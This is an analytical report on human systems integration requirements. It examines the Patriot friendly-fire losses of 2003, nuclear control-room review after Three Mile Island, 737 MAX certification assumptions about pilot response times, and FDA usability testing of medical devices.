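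The department's own HSI policy appears to have stayed in force through the first months of reform. Its HSI page, which uses the new name Department of War, still cites Directive 5000.01 and Instruction 5000.95. *Design Interface and Human Systems Integration* (Harrison 2026), published in the department's acquisition magazine in spring 2026, also uses the instruction's definition. However, a rule can remain in force while programs have less time to follow it. *Department of War Overhauls Acquisition to Speed New Technology to Troops* (Mortin 2026) describes organizations shortening their schedules and running fewer tests of complete systems.

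### More duties than specialists

Official descriptions of HSI cover duties in far more detail than the people available to carry them out. The department's HSI page gives neither the number of specialists nor a budget. The 2011 plan does indicate the size of the problem, putting personnel and related costs at more than $70 billion a year and training at another $20 billion to $30 billion. Those figures came from a 2007 document and cover the whole military, so they do not show how much HSI could save, but they suggest that even a large HSI staff would cost little by comparison.

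The department knows it has a staffing problem. In 2018, its joint committee commissioned an assessment of gaps in HSI. According to the Department of War's page, the needs include career paths and positions for HSI specialists, a permanent training function, and tools for analysis early in acquisition. The specialty still lacked these basics more than 30 years after MANPRINT began.

The JCC(X) program is an example of HSI done with too few resources. A contractor's study team reported that it had "very limited funding", was not part of a larger engineering effort, and had no contact with the ship's potential users. The program could truthfully say that it had paid for HSI studies, but a team that can't talk to users has to guess how they work.

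Suppose the law requires an office to review 60 programs a year, and a proper review takes 400 hours. The reviews would take 24,000 hours, but five specialists working 1,600 hours each would have only 8,000.

The office could review 20 programs properly and ignore the other 40. It could spend about 133 hours on each of all 60, which is enough to read the plan and attend some meetings but probably not to watch mechanics try a repair. Or it could let program offices do their own analysis, then sign what they send. Only the first option gives any program a proper review, but the office has a strong reason to avoid it if the law counts only completed reviews.

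Requiring qualifications would improve quality, but it could worsen the shortage at first. The *Human Systems Integration Policy Statement* from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, the field's professional body, recommends that professional certification "be required for overseeing the performance of all HSI work." This would stop a program from giving the job to whoever was free. But if only three of the five specialists were certified, the office would have 4,800 hours of qualified oversight, enough to review 12 programs properly.

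An office this understaffed would do better to choose its programs openly and start where a bad early decision would have the worst consequences. A ship with a crew of more than 1,200 and no HSI plan would be a good first choice.

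## Testing and follow-up: the Patriot missile system

MANPRINT specialists worked on the Army's Patriot air defense missile system for about 20 years. Yet in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives the fullest account of what the specialists missed. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had studied Patriot since the late 1970s. His account is more believable because he was criticizing his own profession, but he had also warned the Army about Patriot's automation in 1992, so he had some reason to conclude that his warning was right.

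The Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, when human factors work still mostly meant fitting controls and displays to their users. MANPRINT came too late to influence the original design, but it could still have influenced the upgrades of the next two decades, which changed most of what the crew did.

### Two mistakes in eleven engagements

American Patriot units fired at 11 targets in the war, nine of which were Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, counted eight of those nine engagements as successes and the other as a probable success. The remaining two targets were a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, so 18 percent of the engagements were against friendly aircraft.

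The error rate is much lower as a share of flights. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down roughly one for every 20,000. Suppose the software misclassifies one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile. Over 41,000 flights, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of the missiles shown on the crews' screens would be friendly aircraft. A test with 500 friendly flights would have only about a 5 percent chance of revealing the fault. This calculation is simplified, since many flights never came near a Patriot battery, but it shows how software can be very accurate and still be unsafe to trust without checking.

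In the first accident, the software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, but the Tornado did not reply, possibly because its equipment had lost power. The crew fired to protect itself. American investigators found that the crew had followed existing procedures, according to the military news story *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

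The British investigation identified the classification criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training as key factors (FlightGlobal, 2004). The Ministry of Defence's summary, reposted online as *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*, says the criteria were generic but should have reflected the known Iraqi threat. It also says the crew had about a minute to decide, and that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited. Hawley puts the time at less than ten seconds, a difference that matters because a crew with a minute has time to check something.

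After this accident, commanders wanted a second check before Patriot fired, so they had crews put their launchers on standby, which let the computers stay in automatic mode without firing. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how this precaution contributed to the second accident. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor used its own seeker to search for a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18.

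### How operators became supervisors

Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorizes the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where the sky is crowded and a computer can more easily confuse one object with another.

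At first, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot had to engage Iraqi Scud missiles too quickly for people to control each step. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but no accident followed, and the Army ended the war with great confidence in the system.

Hawley traces the 2003 accidents to a chain of decisions that began with what he calls "undisciplined automation". Designers automated what they could and left the rest to the operators. They paid little attention to what those tasks were, whether people could do them, or how to train people for them. The operators became supervisors of a computer, with little to do for long periods and then very little time to act. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the laboratory's review, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed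 by one minute of panic".

Operational tests had also shown that the computer sometimes misclassified aircraft and missiles. Software upgrades did not fully correct this, and the findings did not reach operator training or battle procedures. The Defense Science Board found that the electronic query system had likewise performed poorly in many exercises. The board was "puzzled" that nobody had given the problem enough support to fix it.

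Training stayed much as it had been for older weapons. The Army evaluated crews on the set routines they practiced, so a crew could pass without having to question the computer. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied". The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

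These choices reflected a common belief that automation reduces the need for skill. In *The Human Side of Automation*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) argue that automation often increases it. An operator may have to understand both the automatic and manual modes while getting less practice in the manual one, and also has to know the system well enough to recognize when the computer is wrong.

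The last link was the crews' trust in the system. Hawley describes a culture in which crews were told to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. The Army was supposed to keep automated weapons under "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined the term. In Hawley's experience, developers and users considered the requirement met if a person was at the console.

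Any one of these faults might have been tolerable alone, but Patriot combined fallible software with crews that the Army had trained to trust it. A skilled crew that questions the software can work with it even if it occasionally misidentifies an aircraft, and a poorly trained crew can manage if the software is always right.

Crews need a high level of automation against a large missile attack, and Patriot stopped the Iraqi missiles it engaged, so simply keeping the system in semi-automatic mode would not have been the right answer. Two of the three shortfalls that the Defense Science Board identified, in the query system and in the links between Patriot and other air defense systems, also went well beyond the crew station, and better MANPRINT work on Patriot would not have repaired the Tornado's equipment.

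### What the assessments looked at

A few years after the war, the officer who represented Patriot's users asked Hawley's team, "How did we miss all of the things you wrote about?" The team reviewed the available MANPRINT assessments and test reports going back to the mid-1980s. The test results were showing signs of trouble, but the MANPRINT documents did not discuss the two problems Hawley considered most important: the operators' weakening ability to supervise the computer and their need for much greater expertise.

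One reason was that the assessors kept using much the same methods after automation had changed the operators' job. Early assessments checked controls, displays and symbols against a military design standard, and used questionnaires and interviews to collect experienced users' opinions. These methods suited the original Patriot, which was only a small advance on its predecessor. But a questionnaire can establish only that a symbol is easy to read, not whether an operator will notice that it is false. Hawley adds that operators who are new to a system often "don't know what they don't know".

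When human performance problems appeared, officials most often dismissed them as isolated training issues that the Army could fix later, in its schools or units. Hawley found that most were never addressed. Some may have been training problems, but if a display shows a false missile exactly as it shows a real one, calling the crew's mistake a training issue means the display doesn't get redesigned.

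The Army's test categories made this easier. Test planners classed soldier performance under "supportability", alongside maintenance, rather than as part of system performance, so they could concentrate on the hardware and software and assess the operators mostly with questionnaires. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the software's classification errors, but it never tested that assumption. It could have done so simply by showing crews some false missiles among the real ones and counting how often the crews fired.

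Finally, MANPRINT's specialists assessed their domains separately. The regulation referred to integrating the domains, but Hawley found no mechanism for doing it, and on Patriot, problems that spanned several domains "simply fell through the cracks". Suppose a human factors engineer finds the display readable, a training specialist finds that crews pass their drills, and a personnel specialist finds every post filled. All three could be right without anyone having asked whether a newly assigned lieutenant with that training could recognize a false track on that display in under a minute.

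Adding a domain did not solve this. *20-Year Status Report on the Human Systems Integration* (Zigler, 2015) describes how the Army created the soldier survivability domain in October 1994. The Army's chief of staff wanted to reduce friendly fire, which had accounted for 24 percent of American battle casualties in the 1991 war, and this was the new domain's first listed goal. MANPRINT therefore had specialists whose job included reducing friendly fire more than eight years before the Patriot accidents. However, the Army mostly described the domain as protecting soldiers and their equipment from attack. Patriot endangered the aircraft of other friendly forces, through its combination of software, training and staffing.

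### Was it obvious only afterwards?

A review written after an accident is open to hindsight bias, the tendency to think people should have foreseen whatever happened. Hawley accuses the Army's board of inquiry of this bias. The board recommended a reprimand for the battalion officer in the F/A-18 case because it thought the officer had enough evidence to destroy the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers the reprimand unwarranted. The crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and he doubts they knew for certain that they had fired on an aircraft.

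The same objection applies to Hawley's criticism of the MANPRINT assessors. He says he tried not to judge them by later standards, but trying to avoid hindsight is a weak defense against it. His better reply is that he found no mention in Patriot's MANPRINT documents of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 or the USS Vincennes's destruction of an Iranian airliner in 1988. Both cases were already famous in his field, and after them researchers had written at length about people supervising complex systems.

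He also points to his own warning in an unpublished 1992 paper. A member of the Army's investigating team later told him that it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war. Hawley and colleagues released a version of the paper in 2005, but that was after the accidents, so it can't show what he knew beforehand.

*Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense* (Hawley, 1994) is better evidence because an Army research institute published it almost nine years before the war. Hawley gives Patriot as an example of a weapon that turns operators into supervisors. He warns that such operators may be slow to notice something abnormal, that their skills may decay, and that military users tend to train for automated systems as they did for manual ones. As a remedy, he suggests letting crews choose a level of automation between Patriot's two modes, for instance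 by identifying aircraft themselves and leaving the firing sequence to the computer. He was building a simulator to test ideas like this when the contract ended for lack of funds.

These warnings were about kinds of error, and Hawley admits that his field is very weak at predicting how many errors will occur or when. The 1994 paper could not have told anyone whether to expect two accidents in the next war or none, so a program manager would reasonably have wanted more evidence before changing the design. But the paper was a good reason to test crews in confusing situations. The danger is easier to see in hindsight, but that excuses the Army, which had years to act, much less than it excuses an officer who had seconds to decide.

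### A hollow test and a conditional release

With the causes of the wartime problems already documented, the Army developed a software upgrade, Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), to correct many of those problems. It tested the upgrade with soldiers in 2006 and early 2007, and Hawley's team took part as the MANPRINT evaluator.

The team became worried during the test unit's training because the soldiers were completing the scheduled events but not reaching the performance goals. Hawley feared a "hollow test", a term he takes from GAO for a test that meets the requirement to hold one but adds little knowledge about the system.

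Testing a poorly prepared crew reveals little because a failure could come from either the training or the software. Suppose a badly trained crew fires on 4 of 40 friendly aircraft in a simulation. The Army can't tell whether to change the software or the training course. If a well-trained crew then fires on only 1 of 40, training is probably a large part of the problem. If it also fires on 4, the designers should look harder at the software.

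Planners sometimes respond to a weak crew by scripting the test more tightly, and Hawley saw much of this in the PDB-6 test. Tighter scripting helps the soldiers get through the events, but it removes the surprises that an operator is there to handle. In 1990, Hawley and a colleague had already reviewed a sample of operational tests and found that poorly prepared soldiers were one of the most common reasons a test's questions went unanswered.

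Tests that use only expert crews can miss problems that ordinary soldiers would have, as could earlier weapon tests that used contractors' technicians. Officials need results from both ordinary and well-trained crews to decide whether to change the weapon or the training.

In the PDB-6 test, mistaken engagements like those in Iraq were "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, reported in *Patriot / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program* (2007) that Patriot worked markedly better with other air defense systems than it had in 2002. But the upgrade increased some operators' workload, and some operations required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

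The Army then had to decide whether to give the software to its units. One option was a conditional release, which allows units to receive equipment before the Army has corrected all the known problems. Hawley says his team came under "enormous pressure" to support this option, on the promise that corrections would follow. The team made a strong case that the control and training problems were serious, but the request for release mostly did not address them.

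This episode suggests that better assessments might not have been enough. Before the war, the MANPRINT documents did not discuss the main problems. In 2007, the specialists identified them, with evidence from a test and two fatal accidents, but had little effect on the request.

### Nobody owed a plan for training

The Army's rules required program managers to produce a "get well" plan for correcting faults in their equipment, but required no one to produce one for faults in training. This partly explains why testers could find problems that no one had to act on.

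| | Fault in the equipment | Fault in training |
|---|---|---|
| Who could correct it | The program manager | Training and Doctrine Command for the schools; Forces Command and other major commands for the units |
| Was a corrective plan required? | Yes, as a condition of release | No |
| Who followed its progress? | The Army's independent evaluator | Nobody had a formal duty to |

The independent evaluator could tell the training commands about a problem but judged that it had no authority to make them respond. The commands did not even have to formally acknowledge the problem. Hawley believed that only the Army's operations chief could order them to act.

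The rules therefore gave programs an incentive to label problems as training faults. Suppose testers find crews firing on false missiles. If officials call this a display fault, the program manager has to write a plan, find money and report progress. If they call it a training fault, the manager does not have to do anything, and the organizations that could help do not have to reply. This is true even if officials honestly believe that training is at fault.

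The Army could answer the first three of the four questions for a mandate reasonably well for Patriot, because it had specialists, test dates and an evaluator. On the fourth, it could not say what would happen if nobody corrected a training fault.

### What changed after 2004

The Army did accept that Patriot could be wrong, and it added more oversight to firing decisions. It tried out a new coordination center at battalion headquarters because two people in a van no longer seemed enough to run an engagement. Training began to include situations like those in Iraq, and instructors taught operators to question the computer's classifications.

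The most immediate safeguard came from outside the Army. After the second accident, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without permission, even in self-defense. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017. They reduce the chance of a mistaken shot, but permission may come too late to stop a ballistic missile.

In 2017 Hawley wrote that the Army had not substantially lengthened training, and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Mistakes like those of 2003 continued to occur in tests, especially when events did not follow the test script.

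DOT&E's reports support much of this. In ground tests of the next upgrade, PDB-6.5, Patriot sometimes misclassified targets or engaged ones it should have left alone, according to *Patriot/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)* (2009). In a separate exercise that year, the Army lacked the time and money to test 18 of the 102 critical tasks, and it had to rewrite another 46. DOT&E said that because of these limits it could not determine whether Patriot's ability to meet its MANPRINT requirements had changed.

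Over the next several years, DOT&E kept returning to training.

| Fiscal year | Finding about operators and training |
|---|---|
| 2010 | DOT&E: the system's complexity exceeded operators' capabilities and training |
| 2013 | DOT&E: training remained inadequate for complex engagements |
| 2014 | DOT&E: training remained inadequate for complex engagements |
| 2017 | DOT&E: training remained inadequate, as in the three previous user tests |
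| 2018 | DOT&E: training shortfalls continued, and new human systems integration problems appeared |

The 2017 report also recommended testing units with a representative range of skill and launching targets without telling the crews in advance. Both measures would make a scripted or unusually skilled performance less likely.

Patriot continued to develop despite the repeated findings. In 2018 DOT&E judged the latest version, PDB-8, comparable to or better than its predecessor in effectiveness and survivability. The system had also taken on harder targets, so training may have improved but still fallen short of what operators needed. The details are classified, and the public summaries do not give rates of mistaken engagements to compare with 2003.

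In its 2018 report, DOT&E recommended only that the Army fix the new human systems integration problems. The test data nevertheless supported decisions to field PDB-8 and begin full-rate production of a new interceptor. Those decisions may have been right, since units without the upgrade would have kept an older version with training problems of its own. But the Army had now received the same kind of finding about training for four generations of software.

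A required plan would not have guaranteed a correction. In 2014 Patriot's radar was less reliable than the Army required, and the program office planned to replace it. But the operational test was scheduled before the replacement, and there was no money to replace the radar sooner, so managers accepted the risk. The radar fault at least had an office responsible for it, a planned correction and a recorded decision to wait.

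## Approval by an outside regulator: nuclear control rooms, airliners and medical devices

The Army developed Patriot, tested it and needed it in the field, so an official who refused a faulty upgrade would have kept it from the Army's own units. An outside regulator does not have that conflict. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) neither buys nor runs reactors, and a company can't legally operate one without an NRC license. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has similar power over aircraft designs, as does the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) over many medical devices.

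All three agencies consider human factors before they approve a design. On paper, their rules answer the four questions about a mandate fairly well.

| | Nuclear control room | Airliner | Medical device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must do what? | The applicant shows that operators can run the plant safely from the control room | The manufacturer shows that the aircraft stays safe when equipment fails and pilots respond | The manufacturer finds the mistakes that could seriously harm someone, and tests whether users make them |
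| By when? | Before the NRC issues a license or certifies a design | Before the FAA issues a type certificate, its approval of a design | Before the device goes on sale |
| Who checks? | NRC staff | The FAA, which delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's own employees | FDA reviewers |
| What follows if it is not done? | No license | No certificate | No permission to sell |

The power to refuse approval, in the last row, is much stronger than anything in MANPRINT, where the personnel chief could only influence a recommendation. But the NRC already had that power when it licensed Three Mile Island in the 1970s.

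### Three Mile Island and the control room

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The valve's light on the control panel showed only whether the valve had an electrical signal to open. When the signal stopped, the light went out, and the operators assumed the valve had closed. They thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

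The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that equipment failures started the accident and that poorly trained operators made it much worse. The control room gave them little help. A shift supervisor testified to the Commission that at least 52 alarms were always lit, so operators had to spot any new alarm among them. Inspectors found many instruments out of calibration, and a maintenance tag hid one of the indicators.

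The President's Commission called the operators' actions the major factor in turning an incident into a serious accident. But it traced those actions to deficient training, unclear procedures, control room design and a failure to learn from earlier incidents. It blamed the utility, its suppliers and the NRC, and concluded that an accident like this one was "eventually inevitable".

"Inevitable" is a strong word for a conclusion drawn from one accident. The NRC (1979) was more careful in an analysis that December, writing that design, training and procedures "may have directly influenced" what the operators did. It separated the factors that had directly caused the accident from those that might only have added to the confusion. The NRC's special inquiry also hired outside specialists to evaluate the control room, and Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (1980) reported on the room and the operators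 together in *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance*.

The NRC then ordered the owners of every nuclear plant to carry out a detailed control room design review. Under requirements it issued in 1982, each owner's team had to work out what operators needed to see and do in an emergency, then compare those needs with the instruments on the panels. The team also had to survey the room for departures from human factors principles, decide which mattered, and check that its corrections did not introduce new faults.

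Companies still seeking permission to build had to act earlier, submitting a control room design based on current human factors principles before they committed to making the panels. This deadline is better than telling companies to submit the design "early", because everyone can tell when a company orders its panels, and until then the company can correct the design by changing only the drawings.

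Owners of existing plants had no such option. They could correct many faults cheaply with new labels, colored paint or a line around a group of related controls, but moving a control or adding an instrument could mean rewiring the panel. The largest cost might then be the electricity lost while the reactor was shut down. A 1,000-megawatt reactor produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day, so at $40 each, an extra week's shutdown costs about $6.7 million in lost electricity alone. Owners therefore had good reason to wait for a planned refueling shutdown, and operators used the old panel in the meantime.

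### Reviewing the process as well as the room

In the early 1990s, companies began asking the NRC to certify standard reactor designs before they had worked out the control room in detail. The staff had no finished control room design to review, so they reviewed the company's plan for producing one. According to the NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (1994), existing regulations and guidance had no criteria for judging such a plan, so the staff wrote the model to provide these criteria.

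The 1994 model had ten elements, each with an objective, a list of what the applicant must submit, and review criteria. The NRC's 2004 revision had twelve elements, as does the third revision, *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012).

| Stage | Elements the NRC reviews |
|---|---|
| Planning and analysis | Management of the human factors program; experience from earlier plants; division of work between people and machines; analysis of tasks; staffing and qualifications; human actions that matter most to safety |
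| Design | Displays and controls; procedures; training |
| Checking | Verification of the design, and validation with operating crews |
| Construction and operation | Agreement between the finished plant and the approved design; monitoring of operators' performance |

The model covers much of what the Army included in MANPRINT, such as staffing and training. It also lets the regulator examine the work years before the control room is finished. If the task analysis leaves out an emergency, NRC staff can object before anyone has designed a display for it.

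A company can follow a good process and still produce a bad control room, so the model also calls for crews to try the design in realistic scenarios. Monitoring in operation is also useful because operators' skills and habits, and the tags and alarms on the panel, change after the plant opens. No test before licensing could have caught the 52 alarms that the utility later allowed to stay lit.

To speed up decisions, an executive order of May 2025 gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations. That deadline fell in November 2026, so a new applicant may face different control-room rules. The order also told the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. This limit makes the early part of the review model more valuable, because staff who first see a control room in a finished application have less time to ask for changes.

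### The 737 MAX and the four-second pilot

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had, and in some conditions these engines tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. False readings repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

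The FAA had certified the aircraft, and Boeing had assessed what would happen if MCAS activated when it should not. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) explained in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) how that assessment went wrong. Boeing rated the hazard "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic" and so carries less demanding requirements for equipment, procedures and training.

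The rating depended on how pilots would respond. Boeing assumed that they would readily recognize the unwanted movement, act immediately to counter it without exceptional skill or strength, and follow a memorized procedure. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions, and Boeing made them for flight controls on all its models.

Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would, but it did not simulate a cause for the movement. On the accident flights, the faulty sensor also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and produced warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots therefore had to diagnose several problems at once, instead of the one tested in the simulator, and could not easily tell which mattered most.

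The day before the first crash, a different Lion Air crew flew the same aircraft with the same sensor fault. That crew worked through three checklists, switched off the electric trim that MCAS used, switched it back on, switched it off again when the problem returned, and landed safely. On the accident flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew countered it until the last few times. The Ethiopian crew apparently switched off the electric trim, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim. The NTSB found that the three crews responded differently and that none responded as Boeing had assumed.

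Boeing also had a warning from its own simulator testing, in which a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic" (House Transportation Committee, 2020). Federal guidelines assumed a four-second response. In an email of November 1, 2012, one Boeing employee told another that the reaction time was long and asked whether to raise the hazard rating (Fortune, 2020). Six internal documents mentioned the slow response over several years, according to CBS News. Boeing did not tell the FAA, and no rule required it to.

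The extra six seconds matter because MCAS kept moving the stabilizer during them. Its first push on the Lion Air accident flight lasted 10 seconds. If the stabilizer moved at a steady rate, a pilot who stopped it after four seconds would have had to recover from only 40 percent as much movement as one who took 10.

The test pilot's slow response was a good reason to run a larger test with ordinary pilots and a simulated sensor failure, because an airline pilot with no warning would probably not react faster. A single response cannot establish how quickly most pilots react, and this one came before Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016. When pilots evaluated the extended version in the simulator that year, Boeing left the hazard rating unchanged.

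The FAA could have demanded such a test, because the U.S. Code says it must make, or require an applicant to make, any tests it considers necessary for safety. But its own guidance endorsed the assumption, so it had little reason to ask. It also delegated checks to Boeing's employees, which the House Transportation Committee said created "inherent conflicts of interest".

The approval process could therefore be followed as written and still approve a dangerous design. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* (2020) describes a draft FAA review, begun in January 2019, which found that Boeing had complied with all certification requirements but implied that the assumptions about reaction times were faulty. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, said "it was compliant and people died," according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns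 Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*.

After the first crash, and four months before the second, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that described the symptoms of the sensor fault and told pilots to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. Boeing and the FAA had decided that the software needed changing, but thought the risk was too low to require more in the meantime. The FAA was relying on pilots again, even though the first crash had cast doubt on an assumption about them.

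### What the 2020 law changed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, the act ordered extensive changes to the delegation program and required manufacturers to adopt formal systems for managing safety risks. It also required the FAA to update its requirements and guidance on human factors in the flight deck.

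The most direct response to the MCAS failure is a provision of the U.S. Code that limits the FAA's power to approve aircraft designs. For the aircraft it covers, the FAA may not issue a new or amended type certificate unless the applicant has shown that its design accounts for realistic pilot response times. The applicant must support those times with test data, analysis or another technical method, and take account of scientific consensus among human factors experts. A manufacturer can no longer justify assuming a four-second response by citing FAA guidance alone.

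The provision has two weak points. Congress set the ban to begin the day after the FAA issues a particular set of regulations, so the agency controls when its own restriction starts. And because the law accepts "analysis" as well as test data, a manufacturer might still try to justify a response time without testing ordinary pilots in a simulator.

The NTSB had asked more broadly for manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and for the FAA to develop reliable methods for checking assumptions about pilots. The FAA (2021) planned to carry out the 737 MAX recommendations together with the new law. An industry working group also took up the subject, and GAMA (2023), the association of general aviation manufacturers, included pilot response time and the choice of representative pilots among its twelve main topics.

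### Medical devices: testing the assumption on users

The FDA asks medical device companies for much of the evidence that the FAA lacked. In *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), it tells companies to begin by identifying critical tasks, which are tasks that could cause serious harm if a user did them wrongly or not at all. Companies should judge these tasks by the severity of the harm, because nobody can reliably estimate the probability of a mistake before watching people use the device. Under that approach, Boeing could not have dismissed a hazard by assuming that pilots would handle it.

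The company then revises the design and runs a validation test of the final version. The participants must represent the real users, with at least 15 from each distinct group, such as nurses and patients. The company's employees can almost never take part. Participants get the training that real users would get, then a break of an hour or even several days to give them time to forget some of it. Nobody may coach them during the test.

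A test with 15 people can reveal common mistakes but will probably miss rare ones. If one nurse in ten would make a certain mistake, a test with 15 nurses has a 79 percent chance of showing it, but the chance falls to 14 percent if only one nurse in a hundred would make it. A test in which no one makes the mistake is therefore weak evidence that the mistake is rare. This is a good reason for the FDA to want the cause of each observed mistake instead of just a count.

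If participants make mistakes on critical tasks, the FDA also doesn't let a company simply promise clearer instructions or more training. The company has to provide new test data showing that the change works. The Army had no such rule for Patriot, so officials could call a fault a training issue and take no further action.

None of this is strictly binding, because the document is guidance and uses "should". The legal duty comes from the FDA's rules on how companies manage design. Hoste, Feng and Wiyor's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* cites the rule as it stood in 2016, which required a design to address the needs of users and patients. The current rule incorporates an international standard that makes usability part of the design requirements. A company may propose another way to show that its device is safe, but it has to persuade FDA reviewers before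 it can sell the device, so it has good reason to follow their recommendations.

For years, companies could not easily tell which devices needed a human factors test in their applications, and FDA took more than ten years to settle the question. According to its *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2026), the agency published a draft list of priority devices in February 2016, replaced it with a different draft in December 2022, and issued the final guidance on May 29, 2026. The guidance took effect on August 1.

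FDA staff explained the result in FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), a public briefing. A company uses a use-related risk analysis, which lists every task and the harm that a mistake could cause, to find the critical tasks. It then considers how complex and familiar the controls are, and how well existing safeguards work. The staff gave these examples:

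| Device or change | What the company sends the FDA |
|---|---|
| Better detection software, with no change for the user | A short explanation |
| Larger reservoir for an implanted drug pump, with no change to programming | Reasons why the change affects no critical task |
| New but simple blood lancet, similar to those already on sale | Reasons why a new test is unnecessary, although the device has critical tasks |
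| New touchscreen for programming the implanted pump | A full report, including a new validation test |

These categories determine only what a company submits to the FDA, and it may still have to do human factors work that it does not submit. The FDA recommends that the company keep records of this work whether or not it submits them. Adrienne Lenz, who advises companies on device regulation, writes in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Submissions* (2026) that the FDA's electronic application form now brings human factors into every review, and that this may lead to more validation studies. She also advises companies to have test results ready even when they think the guidance does not require them.

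The FDA's main test comes at the end of development, when changes are expensive. But companies have a reason to try early versions on users, because a serious mistake found in the final test can delay sales. The FDA also encourages companies to submit the test plan for comment beforehand, which at least keeps them from spending money on a test reviewers will reject.

### Did review make infusion pumps safer?

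An infusion pump delivers fluids or drugs into a patient at a rate that a nurse or the patient sets. The FDA's *White Paper* (2010) counted about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving these pumps from 2005 through 2009, along with 87 recalls. US healthcare facilities had more than two million pumps in 2006, so there was roughly one report a year for every 180 pumps. A report does not establish that the pump was at fault, but the FDA concluded that many of the problems came from design. One pump sometimes registered a single press of the zero key as two zeros, which could turn a dose of 10 into 100. Some screens did not make clear whether to enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms.

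The human factors guidance that the FDA published in 2000 had not been enough on its own. The agency admitted that responding case by case was not working. It began asking pump manufacturers for a safety assurance case, an argument that connects each hazard to the design feature that controls it and to the evidence that the feature works. The Federal Register (2014) notice of the final guidance said that companies could correct many of the design problems during their own verification and validation.

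The FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* reports that safety cases did not significantly change the agency's review time in a pilot program of 30 applications, but manufacturers took longer to answer its questions. The FDA also approved more applications, and companies withdrew fewer. The extra work therefore fell mainly on the companies, though it may have saved some of them from a failed application. This evidence is limited because the program was small and the FDA was evaluating its own policy.

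Evidence on safety is less encouraging, though hard to interpret. *A Hazard Analysis of Class I Recalls of Infusion Pumps* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2019) covers 70 recalls in the most serious class from 2001 to 2017. More than half came from 2012 to 2015, after the initiative had begun, with a peak in 2013. But the FDA started inspecting all 20 registered pump manufacturers in November 2011, and more inspections would tend to uncover more faults. Many of the recalled pumps could also have been older designs. Recalls fell after 2013, perhaps because the pumps improved or because inspectors had already found the worst faults.

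The same study suggests a limit to what human factors review could achieve. Gao and colleagues attributed 64 of 72 direct causes to failures of the device itself, such as broken parts and software errors, and only 6 to problems between the operator and the device. But recalls may understate operator problems, because a broken pump door is easy to blame on the manufacturer, while a hospital may treat a wrong dose as the nurse's mistake without checking whether the screen contributed to it.

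Device regulators cannot prevent every mistake. *A review of human factors and infusion pumps* cites a study that found errors in as many as 60 percent of infusions, but these included expired drugs and incomplete labels, which a better pump would not necessarily prevent.

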